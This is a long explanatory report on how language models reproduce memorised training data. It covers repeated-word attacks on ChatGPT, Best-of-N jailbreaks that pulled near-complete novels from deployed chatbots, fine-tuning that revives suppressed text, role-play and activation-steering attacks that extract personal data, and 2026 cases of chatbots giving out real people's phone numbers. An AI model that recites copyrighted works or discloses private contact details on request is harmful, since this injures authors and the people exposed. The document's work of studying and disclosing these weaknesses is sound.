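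Nobody knows exactly why the attack worked. It succeeded only with words that are a single token, and some words were over 100 times as effective as others. The researchers suspect that the repetition acted like the marker that separates documents during pretraining. Models learn to ignore what came before that marker and start a new text, which would explain why ChatGPT stopped behaving like an assistant. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the internal signals for a repeated token came to resemble those for the marker that begins a text. But LLaMA 7B did not output training data under the attack, so this is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

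Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI on 30 August. They gave the company 90 days to deal with it before they published. They also thanked OpenAI for working with them to reduce the problem. The attack did not work on any of the other deployed models they tried.

### Later results on other models

Cooper describes a later experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service, weakening its chat training, and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles came from the original training data, not the fine-tuning examples. Because the public doesn't use this fine-tuned model, the experiment is better evidence of what remains in the weights than of what an ordinary user could obtain.

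The experiments by Ahmed and colleagues mentioned earlier are more relevant to ordinary use because they extracted text from the deployed models. The researchers also chose which book to extract, whereas someone using the repeated-word attack had little control over the output and would have had to search it for anything valuable.

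## Copyrighted text

Researchers have extracted entire copyrighted novels, first from a model with openly available weights and then from a deployed chatbot. The same experiments recovered little of most other books.

### A whole novel from an open model

Cooper and colleagues ran the 50-token test on 14 open models, using the full text of 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used as training data. Every ten characters through each book, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would continue the text exactly. They then calculated the book's coverage, which is the share of its text in at least one passage whose probability reaches a chosen cut-off.

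Companies' claim that memorisation is rare holds for the average passage but not for some books. Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's models, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But passages that the model would produce at least 0.1% of the time covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those it would produce at least half the time covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4%.

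The most heavily memorised books were often very popular, probably because other websites and documents repeat their text. Training choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49%, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B reached about 4% and 6%.

High coverage doesn't show that the whole book can be extracted, because each 50-token test gives the model the preceding 50 tokens of the real text. The researchers also tried to recover all of *Harry Potter* from a single short prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first six tokens of the opening line and repeatedly fed its own output back to it. The only other text they supplied was the next chapter heading, whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

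This experiment did not show what a user could get from a chatbot, because it used a base model without safeguards. The researchers also used beam search, a method that follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't let customers use this method. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that *Harry Potter* was also an extreme case.

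### Testing deployed chatbots

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four deployed models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books, including *1984*, *The Hobbit* and *Catch-22*, were under copyright in the United States, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, were in the public domain. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so their results overstate how much text one could expect to extract from a book picked at random.

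A fourteenth book, *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, served as a control. It was published on 31 July 2025, months after all four models' training cutoffs, so none of them should have been able to reproduce it.

The procedure had two phases:

1. The researchers gave the model the start of the book's opening passage and asked it to continue. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used Best-of-N, the attack that resends a request with random changes, for up to 10,000 attempts. This phase succeeded if a single unbroken match covered at least 60% of the rest of the opening passage.
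2. They then asked the model again and again to carry on, until it refused, announced the end of the book or used up the budget. They supplied no more of the book's text.

The first phase failed for the control book on all four models, as it should have. It also failed on all four for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan, so the procedure doesn't extract text for every older book.

### Near-verbatim recall

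Ahmed and colleagues measured their results by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in the model's output in long, ordered, almost exact passages. They calculated it with a program that works as follows:

1. It finds the runs of words that the book and the output have in common, in the same order.
2. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart, then discards any that are shorter than 20 words.
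3. It joins the remaining runs if they are no more than ten words apart, then discards any that are shorter than 100 words.

If m is the number of matching words that remain and |B| is the number of words in the book, then

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|.

Suppose a text has 1,000 words, and a model's output contains three widely separated matches of 150, 60 and 15 words. The program discards the 15-word match in the second step and the 60-word match in the third, because it is below the 100-word threshold. Recall is therefore 150 / 1,000 = 15%, even though the output contains 225 words of matching text. If the two longer matches had been five words apart, the program would have joined them and recall would have been 21%.

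The 100-word threshold is far stricter than the usual minimum of about 37 words. Ahmed and colleagues chose it to be cautious, because the companies don't disclose their training data. As a result, the measure misses some extracted text, including passages that the model produces in the wrong order.

Recall also does not measure extra text in the output. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5% but repeated long stretches of the novel, so it was not a clean copy.

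### What the four models produced

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Best-of-N attempts | Requests to continue | Cost | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
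| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 began reproducing the novel without a jailbreak, and Gemini produced about three-quarters of it for less than the price of a paperback. The researchers tuned technical settings for each model, partly to avoid output filters, so the experiment shows what a determined customer could get through a programming interface. Someone using the ordinary chat app might have got less.

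Claude's result is the most complete, but it cost about $120 and required a jailbreak. Cooper and colleagues said of their own, much cheaper extraction that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The cost matters less to an author who wants to prove that a model has memorised a novel, since $120 is a trivial expense in a lawsuit.

*Harry Potter* was also unusual among the thirteen books. Most runs recovered 10% or less of a book, but Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, two under copyright (*Harry Potter* and *1984*) and two in the public domain. Even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% of *Harry Potter*, or about 3,200 words.

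Ahmed and colleagues explicitly reject reading the table as a ranking, with Claude the least safe and GPT-4.1 the safest. They used different settings for each model, chose those that yielded the most text, and usually reported a single run. They also used Best-of-N on only two of the models, and it might have changed the results for the others.

GPT-4.1 scored low mostly because of when it refused. It reproduced much of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and then declined to continue. The researchers recovered more from it using a more laborious procedure that supplied more of each book's own text, so its 4.0% score is a minimum for what its weights contain.

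The researchers told the four companies about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures apply to chatbots deployed in 2025.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models. Rando's experiment with *New York Times* articles showed that fine-tuning can bring back text that chat training had suppressed. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made a much larger claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books.

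Researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a plot summary of each, about half as long as the excerpt. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original text. To test each model, they gave it summaries of a book they had left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 replies for every excerpt. They counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a match of at least five words in any of those replies.

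The test set had 81 books by 47 authors. For some authors, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the author's other books. For the rest, they fine-tuned them only on novels by Haruki Murakami, and the models still produced long passages by other writers. The longest unbroken match in a single reply was more than 460 words.

In September 2026, Cooper published a critique of the 85–90% figure. Besides objecting to the five-word matches and to summaries that may leak the text, he made several points about controls and cost:

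- The researchers ran no negative control on books published after the models' training.
- They did fine-tune GPT-4o on invented stories as a comparison, and treated the result as near-zero extraction. But that model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper objected that such a score can't be close to nothing in a control and a fifth of a book in the main experiment.
- They didn't report what the experiment cost. Cooper estimated about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, since the three models together had to write the equivalent of more than 24,000 books.

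Liu and colleagues suggested that readers might use such models to avoid paying for the originals. Cooper replied that a "covered" book consists of scattered pieces, and that putting them in order would require a copy of the book.

In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated books and found that they shared an average of 0.90% of their text by the five-word measure. When they compared a book with a fine-tuned model's replies about an unrelated book, the average was 11.10%. Average coverage in the main experiments was 35.24% for models fine-tuned on the same author and 48.54% for those fine-tuned on Murakami.

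These controls show that chance alone doesn't explain the results, though 11.10% is almost a third of the lower average. They don't test whether the summaries leaked text, because a reply about an unrelated book comes from a prompt that contains nothing about the book being scored. The missing experiment would test this by giving the model summaries of a new book and comparing its replies with that book.

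Liu and colleagues also checked whether summaries that shared more words with an excerpt led to longer matches, and found almost no correlation. This supports their case for long passages, but Cooper had already accepted those. It is little evidence about the short matches he disputes, because the researchers used only the longest match for each excerpt.

A better argument against leakage is that GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged only 7.36% coverage when given the same kind of summaries, and never matched more than 26 words in a row. But fine-tuning on real novels might have made the model better at turning a summary into a novelist's phrasing.

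The most useful addition is a breakdown of the covered text by the length of the match it came from.

| Length of match | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage doesn't come from short, generic matches. For the typical book, however, most of the coverage comes from matches of fewer than ten words, which supports Cooper. Multiplying the shares in the last row by average coverage suggests that passages of at least 50 words made up about 3% of a book in the Murakami experiment and less than 1% in the other.

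For some books, the overlap was far above average. Passages of at least 50 words from the fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, which is more than leakage from a summary could plausibly explain. The models also often recited a part of the book that the summary hadn't described. Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different excerpt than the one summarized, so their wording must have come from somewhere other than the prompt.

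Another experiment tested Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta has released both the base model and the chat version. The base model scored 92.0% on the five-word measure and reproduced up to 2,680 words of a book. The chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The exact percentages have the same weakness as the others, but the lower scores after chat training and the rise after fine-tuning are good evidence that chat training hides memorised text without removing it.

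The experiments show that fine-tuning on ordinary fiction can make a model recite long passages from books outside the fine-tuning data, and that for a few famous books those passages add up to much of the text. They don't show that fine-tuning gives users readable copies of 85–90% of a typical book. Fine-tuning is not a jailbreak, but the result may still matter to a company that fine-tunes a model as a writing assistant and doesn't expect it to recite other people's novels.

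The paper's evidence about where the text came from is also mixed. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted. About 90% of passages longer than 150 words had no exact match there, which suggests the models learned from complete books. But when they ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% had no match. Many of the passages could have come from web pages, although 80 of the 81 books were in at least one of two pirated collections.

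### Song lyrics

Many websites reproduce popular lyrics, so a model's training data may contain many copies of the same song. Some chatbots have supplied lyrics on request, without a jailbreak. When Contreras asked for the full lyrics of John Lennon's "Imagine", Amazon's Nova Pro declined and offered a summary of the song's themes, while Cohere's Command R+ began reciting it. In an example from *HarmProfile* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast produced a long passage of lyrics in response to a plain request for a Taylor Swift song. These single examples don't show how often the models comply.

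A model that stops refusing requests for copyrighted text may still fail to reproduce the text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a feature, a pattern of activity inside a model, that is linked to these refusals. The model normally declined to quote a Taylor Swift song. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model presented several invented lines as a sample of the song.

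A study that counts only refusals can greatly overstate how often a model releases copyrighted text. Suppose a tester asks for ten songs, and the model refuses two, invents lyrics for five and recites three. The 20% refusal rate seems to imply that the safeguard failed eight times, but the model released real lyrics only three times.

*Beyond English* (2025), which compares how models handle lyrics in different languages, deals with this by using four measures:

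- the refusal rate;
- the hallucination rate, meaning the share of generated lyrics that don't match the original;
- the longest unbroken match with the real song;
- ROUGE-L, a score for how much of the wording two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Lyrics need their own measures partly because they are short. Near-verbatim recall counts only matches of at least 100 words, so a model could recite a 40-word chorus perfectly and score zero. That threshold suits novels, where 40 words are a tiny part of the work, but a chorus may be the most valuable part of a song. Rights holders have sued over such outputs, and a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT's reproduction of lyrics infringed copyright.

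### News articles

On 27 December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), it alleged that ChatGPT, when given the opening of one of the newspaper's articles, would continue with hundreds of words that differed from the original in only a few places. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had misrepresented how readily ChatGPT reproduces memorised text.

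*Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) tested these claims on three sets of about 100 *Times* articles each. OpenAI's models had memorised the articles named in the lawsuit significantly better than a baseline sample of news articles, and larger models memorised more than smaller ones.

Both sides' claims can therefore be partly true. The newspaper's examples may be genuine, but lawyers naturally choose their strongest examples, so these are a poor basis for estimating how often ChatGPT recites an ordinary news article. Choosing examples this way is fair in a copyright claim, because courts generally judge infringement work by work.

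The method also required part of the article. News sites often show the opening to people who haven't paid, so this may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. But a model can't have memorised an article published after its training data ended, so extraction threatens a newspaper's archive more than its current stories.

### Close paraphrase and reproduced plot

A model can copy a book without repeating its exact words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that infringement under US law doesn't require identical wording. Courts ask whether the two works are substantially similar.

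If a model given the title of a novel reproduced a page but changed one word in each sentence, near-verbatim recall would still count most of the page, because the program joins matches separated by a word or two. If the model instead rewrote every sentence but kept the same images, the same order and the substance of every line of dialogue, recall would fall to zero. The rewritten page might still infringe copyright, but it would be weaker evidence of memorisation.

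Ahmed and colleagues saw text of this kind from all four models. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had zero recall, but it was still a version of the novel's opening scene, with the same characters, the same pale figure emerging from the trees and a similar fight. The researchers checked by hand that the examples they published weren't copied, but they didn't measure how common such text was. GPT-4.1 may have learned the scene from the novel or from summaries and fan sites that describe it.

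*CopyBench* (2024) measures how much models copy the events and characters of well-known novels. It took the main events and characters from published plot summaries, had models write stories, and counted how many of those events and characters appeared, excluding characters already named in the prompt. For *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the events include two children befriending a boy who visits for the summer, and their father agreeing to defend a black man accused of rape. The first could happen in many novels, and even the second is a premise another novel could share, but a story that contains both, along with a mysterious neighbour called Boo Radley, is hard to explain as coincidence.

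Such a count can't show whether a story infringes copyright, because the law protects an author's expression of a plot much more than the bare idea. A one-paragraph summary of a novel is usually harmless, and chatbots often offer one when they refuse to recite the text. A scene-by-scene retelling nearly as long as the original is much closer to copying, even if it shares no long run of words with the book.

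GPT-4o without fine-tuning was given a detailed summary of a scene from Sally Rooney's *Normal People* and wrote a scene with the same events in different words. The prompt supplied the events, so this is not evidence that the model had memorised the novel. But a user who published the scene could still be copying Rooney's work.

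## Personal data

Personal data is information tied to an identifiable person, such as a phone number, a home address or an identity number. European data protection law uses a similarly broad definition. A company's switchboard number or an email address that begins with "info@" usually doesn't count, because it isn't tied to a particular person.

Researchers show that a model has memorised a novel by finding long passages of the book in its output. But a phone number has only about ten digits, and an email address may be little more than its owner's name, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model memorised it.

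### Four ways to give out a phone number

| Route | Where the number comes from | Typical sign | Extraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Training text stored in the model's weights | The model gives the correct number with web search off and no clues in the prompt | Yes |
| Web search | A page or document the chatbot finds during the conversation | The number appears on that page, and the chatbot can't give it with search off | No |
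| Invention | Digits the model makes up, which happen to be someone's number | The number changes when the user asks again | No |
| Inference | Clues in the prompt or conversation | The model does equally well for people who weren't in its training data | No |

Only recall is extraction, because only then does the number itself come from the weights.

A phone number that a model makes up can easily be one that is in use. If a third of the possible numbers in a range are assigned, about a third of the numbers the model makes up in that range will be real.

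When a model infers personal data, it often relies on digits already in the prompt, such as an office's fax number, which may differ from the phone number by one digit. Models can also infer facts that nobody has written down. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online comment about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The comment never names a country, but the details point to Qatar. In the paper's tests of this kind of inference on 525 invented conversations, larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family.

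A woman hiding from a violent former partner is in the same danger whether a chatbot memorized her address in training, found it online or inferred it from other details. But how the chatbot got the address affects what she can do to stop it being revealed. Deleting a web page does not remove an address the model has memorized, and if a model invents a phone number that happens to be someone's, there may be no record to delete.

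### An early jailbreak of ChatGPT

In 2023 Li and colleagues published *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, an early attempt to obtain private contact details with a jailbreak. They combined a role-play prompt with an invented reply in which the assistant agreed to it. They then asked for a named person's email address and encouraged the model to guess. Many of the addresses belonged to staff of Enron, a US energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed in 2001.

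The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has long since replaced the model. The results are also hard to interpret. Many Enron addresses consist of the employee's first and last names followed by the company's domain, so a model asked to guess an address from a name may get it right without having memorised it.

Developers often strip email addresses from training data automatically, which makes the Enron email dataset a poor guide to leaks in general, according to *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (Nakka, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Researchers keep using it because few other public datasets contain so many real contact details and are known to be in a model's training data.

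### Real and invented addresses in open models

Makhlouf and colleagues used the Enron emails to count how many of the addresses a model writes are real. They tested seven open models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes the emails. They compiled a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the dataset and counted a leak only when a model produced an address or number on the list.

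The largest model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with only an email header whose sender, recipient and subject were blank. Over three such runs, GPT-J produced an average of 374 distinct addresses from the list. When they instead used the first twelve words of real Enron emails, it produced only slightly more addresses, 413, but the average number of phone numbers rose from 76 to 180.

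Many of the email addresses that models write are invented. An earlier study prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B, a smaller model, with sentences that asked for contact details, and reported 245 email addresses. When Makhlouf and colleagues repeated the test, the model wrote an average of 1,632 strings that looked like addresses, but only 27 were on the list. Counting every string in the right format can therefore overstate leakage many times over. The list omits real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile, so the true number of leaks may be somewhat higher than 27.

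The models mostly leaked details that appeared many times in their training data. For example, an address in an email signature recurs in every message its owner sends and every reply that quotes one. The table shows the share of addresses and numbers that at least one model produced in at least one of the 63 runs.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
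|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14 to about 50 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| About 50 or more | 26.9% | 26.3% |

Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have built some of the email addresses from the company's usual pattern instead of recalling them. They still count these as leaks, since the model outputs a real person's address either way. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but an address built from a pattern is not extracted in the sense used here.

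The phone numbers are better evidence of recall, because nobody can work out a number from a name. In the same test, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote about 939 distinct phone numbers per run, and 15 were on the list. About 6.4 billion numbers fit the North American format, so random guessing would average 0.004 matches. Some of the matches could still be partial guesses, because numbers in one office often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possibilities for a model that has learned those digits.

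None of these models had safeguards, and even GPT-J is several years old and tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show what a current chatbot would release.

### Linking a leak to one document

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested how often a model could complete the contact details in a particular document. The test used 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. Maricato gave the open model Pythia-6.9B the text just before the address or number, collected 32 continuations, and then repeated the test with text from an unrelated document. A document counted as leaking only if the model produced the exact address or number after the document's own text and not after the unrelated text.

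By this standard, 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%) leaked. The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. It was 35.8% when the preceding text was computer code or similar material and 12.1% when it was prose. One likely reason is that programmers copy files, along with the author's contact details, from one project to another. Smaller models leaked less, down to 5.6% for a version with 410 million parameters.

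Maricato found no sign that a model leaks less when its developers remove duplicate documents from the training data, although the effect of repetition on the Enron data suggests that it might. The rate was 12.8% for the standard version of Pythia-2.8B and 14.0% for a version trained on deduplicated data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the deduplicated version went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which may have cancelled the benefit, and 500 documents are too few to detect a small effect.

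The mismatched text rules out addresses that the model produces whatever text comes before them, such as a popular website's contact address, but it doesn't rule out inference. If the right text gives a man's name and employer, the model may be able to construct his address from them, and it will fail after the wrong text because those clues are missing. Maricato writes that a model couldn't reproduce by chance an identifier from outside its training data. That is true of a random string, but many email addresses follow predictable patterns.

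Like GPT-J, Pythia is an open model without safeguards, and Maricato did not test any deployed chatbot. An attacker would also need the text just before the address, and someone with that text may already have the address.

### Clues in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that clues in the prompt explain most reported leaks. They tested three open multilingual models in 32 languages. The training data was public, so they could check which addresses and numbers it contained.

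They measured how much of the answer the prompt gives away:

c = L / n,

where n is the length of the address or number and L is the length of the longest run of characters that it shares with the prompt. For an email address, they calculate c separately for the name and the domain, ignoring punctuation and endings such as ".com", and then take an average weighted by length.

Suppose the prompt is "Contact Jane Doe" and the address is jane.doe@example.com. The prompt contains all seven letters of the name, so c is 1 for the name. The longest run it shares with "example" is a single letter, so c is 1/7 for the domain. The average is 8/14, or 0.57. If the prompt also mentioned the company's website, c would be 1, and the model could assemble the whole address from the prompt.

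The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, received the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number. It correctly completed 527 email addresses, about 1.1% of those tested, and 118 phone numbers, about 0.2%. The average c was 0.90 for correct addresses and 0.50 for incorrect ones. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers kept only prompts with c below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical fax number or extension.

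Prompts that gave only a person's name worked even less often, and about 80% of the email addresses they recovered were Gmail addresses, most of them built from the name. Prompts that included the person's email address also recovered a handful of Russian phone numbers, and in every case the email address contained the number's digits.

The paper's best evidence comes from 16,826 further examples that were not in the training data. When the clues were equally strong, the model completed these about as often as the examples it had learned from. It can't have memorised the unseen addresses, so when it had strong clues, it probably inferred most of the addresses it got right.

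The low success rate with weak clues is less persuasive. An address that contains its owner's name shares many characters with any text that names the owner. The "Contact Jane Doe" prompt has a c of 0.57, so it would fail the 0.5 cut-off even though it reveals nothing about the domain. Excluding such prompts removes many ordinary email addresses from the test, including some that the model may have memorised.

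Luo and colleagues also asked the models simply to list email addresses or phone numbers. They describe the leakage as negligible because only 0.28% of the phone numbers from the largest model were real. But a low rate doesn't by itself mean that few people are affected. The model wrote roughly 740,000 phone numbers, so 0.28% was still 2,074. Some of those may have matched real numbers by chance, and an attacker couldn't tell which of the 740,000 were real.

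The objection about clues mostly doesn't apply to the GPT-J results on the Enron emails, because a blank header names nobody. GPT-J must have learned at least the names and the company's domain in training, even if it sometimes combined them by following a pattern. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT in 2023 also provided no clues, and the deployed chatbot released real contact details. Luo and colleagues' objection is stronger against tests that supply the surrounding text, including Maricato's.

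### Prompts in other languages

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (October 2026), Nazare, Profico and colleagues reported results that seem to suggest the opposite. They took the 200 tokens before each of 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles in English web pages from the Pile. They gave these passages to seven open models, first in English and then translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the models had probably never seen the translations.

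The table shows how many correct addresses and numbers three of the models produced.

| Model | Emails, English prompt | Emails, French prompt | Phone numbers, English prompt | Phone numbers, French prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |

Translation reduced recall of memorised facts far more in GPT-J, which was trained mostly on English, than in the two multilingual models. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models store a memorised fact in a form that can be retrieved in several languages. They also found that a faithful translation usually produced internal activity closer to that of the English original than an English paraphrase did.

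But translation leaves most clues intact. A French version of a web page still contains the same personal names, company names and fax numbers, and the main experiments don't control for these. The results are what one would expect if the models inferred much of the personal data from such clues. Their output of Twitter handles, which often resemble a name elsewhere on the page, fell least after translation, with one model producing 91% as many as in English. Their output of phone numbers, which are the hardest to guess, fell most.

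The results from paraphrased prompts are better evidence of recall. When the researchers reworded the English prompts but kept the meaning, the models produced about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles. If names alone were enough, rewording the sentences around them should have mattered less. However, the paraphrases also changed the order in which people and organisations appeared, which may have made the names harder to use as clues.

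The two studies disagree more about how to interpret correct answers than about what they observed. Luo and colleagues show that models can often produce an address they have never seen, so a correct answer does not prove memorisation. Nazare and colleagues show that the exact wording of the training text makes a correct answer much more likely, which is hard to explain without some memorisation. Both findings can be true, because a model may recall some addresses and infer others.

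The studies disagree about how often models answer correctly. GPT-J completed 15.5% of the email addresses in Nazare and colleagues' English test, but only 0.95% when Luo and colleagues tested it on Enron emails. The two teams used different documents, which may account for much of the gap, but neither study explains it.

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by translating web pages that a model has never seen and testing whether it completes the email addresses on them as often as those on pages it has seen. If it did, the model would have inferred the addresses in the cross-lingual leaks rather than recalled them. Until someone runs this test, the translated prompts are weak evidence of extraction, weaker than the phone numbers that GPT-J produced from blank headers.

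### Incidents in 2026

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Those affected included a software developer in Israel who began to receive customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number, according to *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026). Guo's article also covered research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026) names the researchers as Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, and describes the work as ongoing.

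The calls to the developer can't establish how Gemini produced the number. It may have memorised the number and attached it to the wrong company, found it on an inaccurate web page or made it up.

Matt Novak, a journalist, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave one he had used for many years, along with a former home address. Both appeared in a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016, which ChatGPT seems to have found by searching the web. When he asked for another number, it gave him one that belonged to a different Matt Novak.

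This case therefore probably involved web search, not extraction. It wasn't a jailbreak either, because Novak simply asked. But the reply broke OpenAI's privacy rule, so the safeguard failed.

Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Novak's private number. He told Grok that it was a matter of life and death, and told Claude that he had once had the number and forgotten it, but both still refused. These were one person's simple jailbreak attempts, so they are weak evidence of how the chatbots would handle a more skilled attacker. Although Perplexity withheld the number, it supplied his username on Signal, a messaging app, and Gemini correctly named him as the owner of a different number, which he gives out freely.

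The clearest harm came from people who weren't looking for personal data. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man who received calls from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies because Gemini and ChatGPT had mistakenly given them his number. He received at least eight calls or messages between August and October. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) identifies him as a Spanish engineer and reports that experts were investigating the source of the error.

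Why the chatbots gave out his number is also unknown. Spanish phone numbers have nine digits, so chatbots that picked digits at random would almost never produce the same man's number twice. Two companies' products gave out his number for several different businesses, which suggests a common source, such as a web page both could find or a document in both sets of training data. Alternatively, his number may look like a typical example number, which different models might generate independently.

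Refusing requests for personal data would not have protected him, because the customers made a harmless request for a business's number and nothing in the reply showed that the number belonged to a private person. To catch the mistake, the chatbot would have had to check the number against the business's own website.

### Identity numbers and other sensitive details

There is much less evidence on identity numbers than on emails and phone numbers. None of the experiments by Makhlouf, Maricato, Luo and Nazare and their colleagues tested passport, social security or tax numbers. Nazare and colleagues warn against applying their leakage rates to government identifiers, financial information or health information without separate tests.

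There is reason to expect models to reproduce identity numbers less often than phone numbers. People put their phone numbers in email signatures and on websites but rarely publish their identity numbers, and models seldom reproduced Enron contact details that appeared only a few times. A number from a stolen database that many websites have copied could be an exception. Even a low rate could do serious harm, because an identity number is much harder to replace than a phone number and criminals can use it to impersonate its owner.

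Testing would also be more difficult. Many identity numbers include a check digit, calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors. A model can learn that rule and invent a number that passes the check, so passing doesn't show that the number is real. Researchers would need to find the number in the training data or in an official record, and they usually can't search official records.

Inference is also a problem for some countries' identification numbers. An Italian tax code consists mostly of letters and digits derived from the holder's name, sex, and date and place of birth. A model given those details could produce much or all of the code by following the rules. A test that counted this as extraction would repeat the mistake Luo and colleagues found with email addresses.

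Other sensitive facts, such as sexual orientation, have no fixed format. When Nakka and colleagues altered the internal activity of three open models, each model gave an answer for at least 80% of the public figures whose sexual orientation it had not disclosed before, though the answers were not always true.

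## Defences against hateful and sexual output

Removing hateful and sexual text from a model's training data is not enough, because the model can still compose such text from ordinary words. Companies therefore try to stop it before, during or after the model writes it. Much of their recent work on safeguards concerns weapons and cyberattacks, and there is less public evidence about how well safeguards stop hate and erotica.

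### Input classifiers

An input classifier scores the user's message for each kind of forbidden content. The company chooses a cut-off and blocks messages that score above it. A lower cut-off catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Many companies that build apps on language models use classifiers trained by a larger developer. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Inan and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) trained the first version on about 14,000 examples in six categories. It scored 0.945 out of 1 on their own test set but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of messages that people had sent to a real chatbot. The score reflects both how much harmful text the filter catches and how often its flags are correct. Part of the drop probably comes from ToxicChat's different definition of harmful text, but developers who adopt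 the filter face the same problem if their rules differ from Meta's.

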